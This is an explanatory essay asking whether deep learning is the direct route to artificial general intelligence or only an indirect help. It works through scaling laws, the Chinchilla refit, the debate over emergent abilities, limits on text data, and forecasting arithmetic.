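# Is deep learning the direct route to artificial general intelligence, or only an indirect help?

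## What the question asks

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce a measured error. Most of the AI systems that have drawn public attention since the early 2010s, from image classifiers to chatbots, use it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single system that at least matches human ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect the first AGI to be developed from today's networks. Others expect it to have a different method at its core, and think that deep learning either speeds up or slows down the search for that method.

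### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and sends the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights, with a few other adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters, and a large model has many billions of them. Nobody sets them by hand. A training program starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired output and condenses the error into one number, the loss. It then works out in which direction a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the procedure on fresh data. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, one round is

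$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

All this takes compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed (FLOP). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, reports that the compute behind the leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted most of the survey's text, and people checked it.

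A large language model (LLM) is a network that developers first train to predict text. For each next word, or piece of a word, the network assigns every candidate a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6. Almost all LLMs are transformers, a network design from 2017 in which the computation at each position in a text draws on other positions, weighted according to their content. This lets the network use a name from three paragraphs earlier when it processes a pronoun.

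In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of data. This stage often uses the most compute, and it produces what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a base model, which has general background knowledge. Developers then train the model further on smaller, selected data and by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a set of software tests scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. When software tests do the scoring, the model has no human answer to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains to techniques of this later stage, including letting a model use more computing power while it generates its output. A conclusion about text prediction therefore does not settle the question for deep learning, or even for LLMs as companies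 now build them.

The definition of AGI above covers what a system can do, not how it gained that ability. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarises François Chollet's alternative, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a network that needs vast amounts of practice to master a task is further from AGI. Forecasts also depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

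### Two tests inside one word

"Deep learning drives progress towards AGI" can mean that deep learning will be part of AGI or that it will make AGI arrive sooner, and people who argue over the sentence often mean different things by it.

Deep learning passes the composition test if the first AGI learns and reasons mainly with neural networks descended from present ones. It does not pass if the system merely includes a neural network.

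The counterfactual test is to estimate how much later AGI would come if deep learning research had stopped. This can't be estimated without specifying when the research stops and what the researchers do instead. A halt in 2012 would take away far more than a halt this year. The test should also let the people and money move to other kinds of AI, because the complaint that deep learning holds AGI back only makes sense if they would have gone there. If the researchers had all stopped working on AI, the halt could hardly have brought AGI forward.

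Neither answer settles the other, which leaves four combinations.

| | Without deep learning research, AGI comes later | Without it, AGI comes no later |
|---|---|---|
| **The first AGI learns and reasons mainly with descendants of present networks** | Direct route, and the research brought the date forward | Direct route, though another method would have arrived as early |
| **The first AGI has another method at its core** | Incidental contribution | Detour if AGI would have come sooner; no contribution if the date is the same |

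The top right cell looks odd, but rival inventions sometimes develop close together, so AGI being a neural network would not by itself show that the research was indispensable. Most of the current dispute is over the left column. Someone who puts AGI in the lower left cell can accept every optimistic claim about how deep learning has helped the field's budgets and tools, and still deny that a better chatbot is a step towards AGI.

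The composition test also needs a level of description, because "descended from" is a matter of degree. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander draws the history of LLMs as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. He then looks for the most recent ancestor that LLMs and the first AGI will share. He guesses that AGI will very likely use neural networks and will probably use deep learning. By his account, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects them to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Under the composition test, LeCun's forecast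 would make deep learning a direct route to AGI, even if LLMs turn out to be a detour. Marcus's could make it direct or indirect, depending on how much of the learning and reasoning the "something else" does.

### Three cases

Suppose the first AGI is an LLM to which engineers have added lasting memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts tests of human cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, with 100 as the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57 overall, and both it and its predecessor GPT-4 scored zero for storing new information from recent experience. A perfect memory would have raised GPT-5 only to 67, and memory alone would not have made it an AGI, because this definition demands parity across the whole profile, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. If engineers add memory by further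 changing the network's own parameters, the answer to the composition test is clearly yes. If the model instead writes notes to a database and reads them back later, the answer is a little less clear, because part of what the system has learned is stored outside any network. But the network still writes the notes and does all the reasoning with them, which is enough to satisfy "mainly", so deep learning is the direct route in both cases. On the counterfactual side, without deep learning research there would be no LLM to extend, and AGI would come later unless some rival method was close behind.

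Suppose a symbolic reasoner, a program that derives conclusions by applying explicit rules to statements, uses a neural network only for vision. The network turns camera images into a list of objects, and the program applies its rules to that list. The machine would be blind without deep learning, but it fails the composition test because the network only supplies input to the reasoning. How much deep learning contributed then depends on the best alternative. If engineers could have had adequate vision from another technique two years later, and everything else was ready, deep learning made the machine possible two years sooner.

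The results of the two tests differ most if LLM agents (language models that work through long tasks with tools such as a programming environment) discover a brain-inspired algorithm that becomes the first AGI. Calling the algorithm brain-inspired does not settle whether it is still deep learning, because present networks were also inspired by the brain, and Alexander counts the brain itself as a neural network. The answer depends on whether the algorithm keeps layered networks and loss-reducing training, with some part exchanged, or replaces them. If it replaces them, the finished machine contains none of today's technology, but deep learning may still have brought AGI forward by however long human researchers would have needed to find the algorithm unaided, which could be decades. Deep learning might also save no time. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which current architectures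 fall short of general intelligence and also cannot invent the architecture that would reach it, so people have to make the conceptual leap first.

### The discussion of 2017

The distinction predates today's chatbots. *Performance Trends in AI*, a post Sarah Constantin published in January 2017, collected scores in chess, Go, arcade games, image and speech recognition, translation and other language tasks to see where deep learning had improved results beyond the earlier trend. She found clear jumps in image and speech recognition and none in strategy games or language tasks. The finding about language is now out of date. She concluded more broadly that the record held no empirical evidence that the algorithms of the day were headed for general AI in the near future. She also quoted the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who saw progress in general approaches for building narrow systems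 but not in general approaches for building general ones.

In a discussion of *Performance Trends in AI* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that deep learning by itself is probably not general intelligence, but distinguished this from the claim that nobody is making progress towards general intelligence, which did not seem safe to assume. Another observed that grandmaster chess had long been easier for computers than looking at a cat and saying "cat", and that deep networks were filling that gap, though others might remain.

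A later commenter argued that progress towards AGI was certainly happening if one counts indirect progress, such as more money for the problem and solved problems of perception. Solving perception makes work on symbolic AI more worthwhile, because a symbolic reasoner can use deep learning to perceive. The commenter described robots, drones, smart cars, better hardware, datasets and fast perceptual algorithms as "stuff" waiting for someone to plug AGI technology into it, and expected that having more of it would lead more people to try hard to build that technology. The commenter compared this to the period from 1960 to 1990, when the internet, databases, operating systems and computer science degrees helped create the conditions for machine learning without being machine learning.

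The list credits deep learning with too much when it is used to argue for an incidental contribution. Deep learning research produced fast perceptual algorithms and attracted corporate money, but drones and the internet would exist without it, so they fail the counterfactual test. The historical parallel holds up better. Databases did help machine learning, but the commenter does not draw the consequence that nobody in 1985 could have predicted the date of machine learning's breakthrough from improvements in databases.

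### Why forecasters care

A forecaster who watches benchmark scores is in a similar position, and an invented example shows why the choice of reading matters. Suppose scores on a benchmark are 60 points below the level of AGI and have been rising 15 points a year. Then, in one year, they rise 30 points.

If deep learning is the direct route to AGI, the benchmark score measures how much distance is left. After the surprising year, 30 points remain, which would take two years at the old pace. The forecaster had expected to have three years left at this point, and so can calculate from the benchmark that the forecast should be shortened by one year.

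If AGI has to wait for another method, the benchmark score doesn't measure how far away AGI is. If that method has a 5% chance of turning up in any given year, the expected wait is 20 years. A good result might draw in money and talent and raise the yearly chance to 5.5%, which would cut the expected wait to about 18 years. That is a larger reduction in years than on the direct route, but it removes only a tenth of the wait instead of a third. The benchmark doesn't measure the rise from 5% to 5.5%, and estimating it requires studying where the money goes and who uses the new tools for what. If deep learning is a detour, and its success pulls researchers away from the method that is needed, the same result might lower the yearly chance to 4.5% and lengthen the expected wait to about 22 years.

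Few forecasters are certain which reading is right. A forecaster who gives the direct route and the incidental contribution a 50% chance each would have expected a wait of 11.5 years before the surprise, and expects about 10 after it. If the surprise also raises the probability of the direct route from 50% to 60%, the expected wait drops to about 8.5 years. More than half of the revision then comes from the forecaster changing their mind about what kind of evidence the benchmark is.

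Real forecasts differ by about this much. Sarma and colleagues say that whether current architectures are sufficient is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. In their scheme, forecasters who think incremental improvements are enough expect AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s, those who think it needs targeted innovations in architecture expect it in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and those who think it needs a new paradigm expect it in the 2050s or later. The scheme sorts people by the composition test alone, so it leaves out a forecaster who thinks that a new paradigm is necessary and that LLMs will help to find it soon.

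Alexander thinks the choice matters less than this suggests. He estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which a thing that has lasted a years has an even chance of lasting another a. In the usual form of the rule the chance that the wait ends within t years is

$$P(t) = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years, and the chance of one reaches 25% after three. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so for an advance of its size the median wait is sixteen years, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five. Someone who is sure that AGI needs another such step should therefore give that step a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. He adds that laboratories have little reason to abandon LLMs while scaling still improves them, and that a successor would probably start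 from wherever LLMs had stopped and progress at the same rate. If so, the trend in LLMs can be used to forecast AGI even if AGI is not an LLM.

The arithmetic is right, but the rule is based on only a single interval in each case, and it predicts when the next advance of a certain size will come rather than the particular advance that AGI requires. If two or three such advances are still needed, the early dates become much less likely. The claim about the successor's starting point is more interesting. In terms of the counterfactual test, it is a bet that the computers and money built up for LLMs will transfer to whatever comes next.

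## The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that general intelligence results from training simple neural networks at sufficient scale on diverse data. If it is right, the method for AGI already exists, deep learning is the direct route, and most of the remaining work is buying computers and collecting data.

### The strong version, the weak version and the bitter lesson

The essayist Gwern Branwen set out the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and used an architecture that was already two years old. Branwen had expected the gains from size to be tapering off by about 100 billion parameters, but they weren't. According to the strong version of the hypothesis, once researchers find one architecture that scales well, such as the transformer, they can train larger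 and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything in its data.

Branwen attributed a weak version to DeepMind. On this view, AGI needs a set of modules that together do what a mammalian brain does. Each module would be very large and would improve with scale, but people would still have to invent the modules one at a time, which he thought would probably take another decade or two. If the modules are descendants of today's networks, both versions pass the composition test. On the strong version, a forecaster can extend a trend in capability for as long as the money lasts, but on the weak version the trend covers only existing modules, and the forecaster can't use it to predict when someone will invent the next one.

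People often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton for the same claim. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, many researchers had tried to encode an understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 won by massive search. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. Go and computer vision later followed the same pattern. Sutton thinks researchers keep building in knowledge because it always helps at first, even though it later holds them back.

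Sutton's claim is broader than the scaling hypothesis, but weaker. He says that two methods, search and learning, seem to scale without limit. Neural networks are only one way to learn, and learning of any kind played little part in the 1997 chess program. His claim would still hold if the first AGI were a gigantic search program, or if it used a learning method that nobody has invented yet. It is a reason to bet on methods that can use more compute, but it leaves open whether present networks are enough. One of his closing remarks even seems to count against LLMs. He wants agents that can discover things as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered, and a network trained to predict the internet's text contains many human discoveries.

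Neither essay lays the argument out step by step. The strong version needs something like these four premises:

1. A network's loss falls predictably as its size, its data and its compute grow.
2. A low enough loss requires the abilities behind the data, such as reasoning.
3. The network can use those abilities on tasks that were not part of its training.
4. Developers can obtain the compute and the data that this takes.

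### How loss falls with scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They found that the loss follows a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. For the number of parameters N the fitted formula was

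$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where N_c is a constant, so each doubling of the network's size multiplies the loss by 0.95. For compute the exponent was 0.050, and ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This is the best early evidence for the "simple" part of the scaling hypothesis, since it suggests that clever design matters little compared with size. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends flattening at the upper end, though they pointed out that the curves must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

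Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted the loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even a reader who knew everything about English could not be sure how a sentence would continue. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on limited data. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

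Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94.$$

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the two shrinking terms fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much compute.

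Whether this is a large improvement depends on the comparison. At a loss of 1.94, the network gives the actual next token a probability of about 14% (as a geometric average). At 1.81 the probability is 16%, and for the ideal predictor it is 18%. The total loss has fallen by only 6%, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no minimum loss above zero, would give a fall of about a fifth for the same hundredfold increase. But the part of the loss that training can remove has halved.

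The two teams also disagreed about how to divide extra compute between network size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by the same factor, about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to the size of the training steps. Developers shrink the steps on a schedule during training, and a run gives its best result when the schedule ends at about the same time as the training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, so the losses they measured partway through were worse than shorter runs with their own schedules would have achieved. This made extra size look more useful than extra data.

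DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. On MMLU, an exam with questions from 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Most of the largest models up to then had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The field had a good formula for the loss in 2020 but still used its compute badly for two years. Correcting this improved performance as much as a large increase in compute would have, without changing the kind of network.

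The correction also contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the 2022 paper's charts and found that the published constants did not fit them. Part of the misfit came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when D is in the hundreds of billions. The rest came from a fitting program that had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

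| Fit | Floor (E) | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The two fits roughly agree on the models that people had trained, but they disagree about how much improvement is still possible. Their estimates of the floor differ by about 0.12, as much as the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute on the original fit. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so nobody knows very well how close a given model is to it.

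Scaling laws of this type closely match the runs used to fit them and can reasonably predict the next step up in scale. Longer extrapolations are also less reliable than the smooth curves suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

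### What a low loss requires

Branwen's "pretraining thesis" is the argument that prediction leads to intelligence. He explains it by following one network through training, using illustrative numbers for its loss in bits per character. A network that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning that *e* is more common than *z* lowers this to about 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it to below 3. By about 2 bits, the network's sentences have started to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines at a time.

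After that, the gains become tiny and what remains is harder to learn. In Branwen's example, Janelle eats ice cream because she likes sweet things. A network that has learned nothing about gender can only guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the sentence's seventy or so characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors such as describing someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits, and he argues that everything the network still fails to understand must lie in the gap between its loss and theirs. To close the gap, a network would have to reason about causes, keep track of the people in a story and follow arguments, because it could not predict the text as well otherwise.

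Branwen called this argument logically impeccable but said it had never convinced him before GPT-3. Training might still not reach the end point the argument describes, and he listed several possible reasons. There might be too little text in the world for such rare lessons to stand out from the noise, the necessary networks might be impossibly large, or a network might keep absorbing facts and never learn to reason. The last worry is serious because training reduces average loss, and a network can lower that as much by memorising a million more names and dates as by learning a little more logic. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Branwen expected networks to memorise a huge number of facts before learning to reason becomes worthwhile.

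The floor in the Chinchilla formula, E, makes the difficulty worse. If the valuable abilities appear in the last few hundredths of loss above E, and estimates of E differ by more than a tenth, then a model with a loss of 1.81 could be most of the way to them or not very near. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss fairly well and still not know what the model will be like to use.

Empirically, a model's loss correlates fairly well with its abilities, and more closely within one family of models than across families. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises research finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their size and architecture differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews evidence that abilities follow loss more closely than they follow the number of parameters. The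 pretraining thesis predicts these findings, which are the strongest evidence for it.

But even if a model's abilities are linked to its loss, forecasters may not be able to extrapolate from that link. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how scores on the 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they fell, rose before falling again, fluctuated erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

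They also found that the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison. Models trained on one collection of web pages seemed to learn a question-answering task faster than models trained on another when loss was measured on web text, but slower when it was measured on computer code. Any claim about "a low enough loss" therefore needs to specify the text used to measure it. The data is also limited, since it comes from two projects, one of which trained no model larger than a billion parameters, and results from small models are noisy. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar split in the wider literature, where test accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments but frequently departs from it in the messier conditions of real development.

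### The dispute over emergent abilities

Tasks on which scores stay flat and then rise sharply have caused the most argument. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper gives dozens of examples. In one, GPT-3's score on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

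Results on the Word in Context test bear on whether AGI needs new methods. In this test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was at fault. They suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times GPT-3's compute, then did better than chance without any such change. This is only one test, and other failures may still require new methods, but it shows that a model's failure at a certain size is weak evidence that a new method is needed.

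Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps in performance come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. Steady improvement on individual tokens can then produce a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, gets about 0.1% of answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11% right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%.

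Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six of their emergent tasks, they also measured the loss on the correct answers, and it improved even at model sizes where the score stayed near chance. But they argued that all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers. In later work, better metrics remove some of the irregularity, but Lourie and colleagues cite other cases that stay "stubbornly emergent" whatever the metric.

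The argument matters less for forecasting than it seems to. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, someone who tracks the success rate per token can predict the jump. But hardly anyone had tracked that rate for the abilities that surprised people. Economic value also often depends on the all-or-nothing score, since a program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all.

### How far away human-level prediction is

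In a footnote, Branwen tried to work out how much compute it would take to predict text as well as people do. He used the curve that OpenAI had fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller siblings,

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048},$$

with C in petaflop/s-days (one is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. He then assumed that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's, so that the human figure is about 0.86, and solved for C. The answer is 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3.

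He called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it depends almost entirely on the assumption that GPT-3's error is twice a human's. He could find no human score on the text in question, so he inferred the ratio from other tests. The human score on one of these was itself an extrapolation, and on another it was a range that OpenAI had stated without a source. Because the exponent is only 0.048, the result is extremely sensitive to the ratio. If GPT-3's loss were one and a half times a person's, the formula would require about 4,700 times the compute, and if it were three times, about 9 billion times.

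The curve also keeps falling instead of leveling off at E, the loss of an ideal predictor. People can't on average predict better than that, so their loss must lie above E, but a curve that levels off needs much more compute to reach it. Even a correct estimate would give only the compute needed to predict text as well as a person, not to match people at nearly all economically relevant work. A system could reach AGI with less compute if the predictions it still makes worse than people are mostly about trivia, or need more if important skills leave little trace in text.

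Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what the next halving would bring. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure is in nats, which use the natural logarithm. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter. This mistake hardly hurts his case, because it means that GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

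### Using the abilities on new tasks

Branwen was most impressed that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. He called this meta-learning and explained it by a competition inside the network. Parameters that memorise sums are easy to find and do well early in training. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store, so with enough data a procedure that adds becomes the more efficient way to predict them. By the same reasoning, when the data contains enough different kinds of task, a general procedure for picking up tasks becomes more efficient than a separate method for each.

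The explanation is plausible for addition but is a conjecture for the general procedure, although the results of Wei and colleagues fit it. Some techniques for using a model on new tasks work only on large models. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but helped models with about 70 billion. Asking for intermediate steps before the answer worked better than asking for the answer alone only when training compute reached around 10²³ FLOP. These thresholds can change, as other researchers soon got smaller models with a different transformer design to follow instructions.

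This evidence is hard to interpret because it is unclear what counts as new to a network trained on much of the internet. OpenAI dropped five language-modelling tests from its evaluation of GPT-3 because all or much of their text was in the training data. The training text can also contain many examples of a task that is not part of the training objective, as it certainly does for translation and arithmetic. The record up to GPT-3 and PaLM supports the claim that scale helps a network recombine material from its training data. Whether scale also helps with tasks unlike anything in that data is a separate question, which tests such as the ARC-AGI puzzles are designed to isolate.

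### Compute and text

The 2.2-million-fold increase is an uncertain target, but it indicates the scale involved. Branwen calculated that the largest training runs would reach it in 2027 if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, though he noted that most people expected the trend to break. Growth has been slower. At the four- to sixfold yearly increase that Sarma and colleagues report, reaching the same multiple would take eight to ten and a half years from 2020, until sometime between 2028 and the end of 2030. Such a run would have cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. Branwen expected falling costs to reduce this to about $1 billion by 2038, so a developer who wanted it a decade sooner would have to pay far more.

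Text may run out first. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated that a network with 10 trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion tokens, which would take 1.75 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A single run of that size would use nearly the entire stock. PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and if training compute grows four- to sixfold a year from there, it will reach the necessary level in 2027 or 2028. Branwen's human-level run, at 20 tokens per parameter, would need about 1,500 trillion tokens, five times the central estimate.

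These calculations assume that developers keep to the ratio of tokens to parameters that minimises the loss for a given training budget, but many deliberately don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. This uses more text for the same compute. Better text has the opposite effect, and Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which higher-quality data lowered the best ratio. Developers can also reuse text. Chinchilla's training included Wikipedia 3.4 times over, though its developers vouched for their scaling results only when a model sees its data once. Developers can also use pictures, video, text written by other models, and reinforcement learning, which produces its own practice material. All of these may help a great deal, but the published curves for text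 don't show by how much.

### What Epoch's index adds

Companies keep the loss of their leading commercial models mostly secret, so outsiders have to follow progress through test scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that models from different years can be compared even after the older tests have become too easy. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of about 126 for March 2023 and GPT-5 a score of 150 for August 2025. Its page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167 for September 2026. On Epoch's latest figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

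So progress has not stalled, and the more confident predictions that it was about to were wrong. However, no score on the index is defined as AGI, and a steady 14 points a year can't be turned into a date without choosing one. The index also doesn't show why scores rose, and GPT-5 is an awkward case for the scaling hypothesis. It got the best score on the index, even though Epoch found that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier.

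This doesn't refute the scaling laws. They describe what happens when developers change the size of the network and the amount of data but hold the rest of the training recipe fixed, and Chinchilla had already shown that a better recipe can produce a better model with the same compute. It also doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models. If a company gets more improvement per dollar from something else, such as reinforcement learning after pretraining, it will spend its money there even if the old scaling curve still holds.

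The finding does undermine a common shortcut in forecasting, which is to attribute growth in capability entirely to growth in training compute. Some of the rise in the index came from better data, better algorithms and later stages of training. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the index will slow in proportion if compute growth slows, or use the old trend to estimate the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The case for the strong version also becomes harder to assess. Its supporters can say that reinforcement learning is one more thing to scale, which Sutton would probably accept. But the more stages they add, the less the result tests the claim that a simple network and enough data would have been sufficient.

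### How well the premises have held up

In notes added in 2025, Branwen reviewed his 2022 forecasts. He judged that neural networks had largely taken over the analysis of tables, where other methods had long done better. He had also expected very large vision models to resist images designed to fool them, but nobody had shown this, partly because researchers had moved on to smaller models. He had predicted that the ability to keep learning after training would come naturally with scale, and he thought research strongly supported this, though nobody was using it in practice. He considered his most important error to be the forecast that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The overall pattern seems about right, though an author is not an ideal judge of his own forecasts. Scale did well where developers applied it and had plenty of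 data, and several of the more ambitious predictions went untested because it was easier to make money in other ways.

The fall of loss with scale is by far the best supported of the four premises, at least for one recipe and a modest extrapolation. There is also evidence for a weaker form of the claim about abilities, since models with lower loss are usually more capable and larger models have overcome some limits once attributed to their architecture. Nobody has tested whether a low enough loss brings all the abilities that went into producing the text, because nobody knows what loss would be low enough. The evidence that networks carry their abilities over to new tasks is good for familiar material but unclear beyond it. Developers have found the compute they need so far and will probably run short of text first. It is not known whether other kinds of data can replace text at the same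 rate.

The strong version may never get a clean test, because a company would have to spend many billions of dollars on a plain text predictor when it already knows cheaper ways to improve its models. If the first AGI comes from the mix of methods that companies use instead, it will still descend from present networks. Deep learning will then have been the direct route, even though nobody found out whether scale alone would have been enough.

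## How much can be added before it is a different method

Companies no longer sell plain text predictors. They train their models in several stages, attach tools to them and let them reason at length before answering, and they will keep adding things. A useful boundary has to count some of these additions as deep learning but not all of them. Counting all of them would make it impossible to show that deep learning isn't the direct route, and counting none would let someone say that deep learning has already failed.

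### Prosaic AGI

In November 2016 Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, proposed the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He pictured a large neural network that reproduces quick human thinking, combined with simple mechanisms such as attention and short- and long-term memory, all trained with some form of reinforcement learning.

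The scaling hypothesis is narrower than the idea of prosaic AGI. Any AGI it predicts would be prosaic, but a prosaic AGI could need a dozen known techniques and years of engineering to combine them, and it might be no larger than today's models. The literal meaning of "prosaic AGI" also includes an AGI built from old symbolic methods, though Christiano was thinking of machine learning.

He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data do surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. He also thought that someone in 1990 who was forced to write down a concrete way for an AGI to work could easily have put 10–20% on the same cluster of methods, so the idea was not just a reaction to the latest successes.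 If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years (2026 to 2036).

These reasons are modest, but the number they were meant to support was also modest. A lack of good objections shows only that something may be possible, and the 1990 exercise is a guess about the past by someone who knew which methods had since worked. The results with GPT-3 and its successors are much better evidence than anything Christiano had in 2016.

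The main doubt is that intelligence may depend on an algorithm nobody has found. In a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI will improve, Rob Bensinger asked them to suppose that an algorithm unlike current approaches could match human scientific reasoning without huge amounts of compute. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he was puzzled about how the question could be informed by a historical rule that innovations almost always have a low impact.

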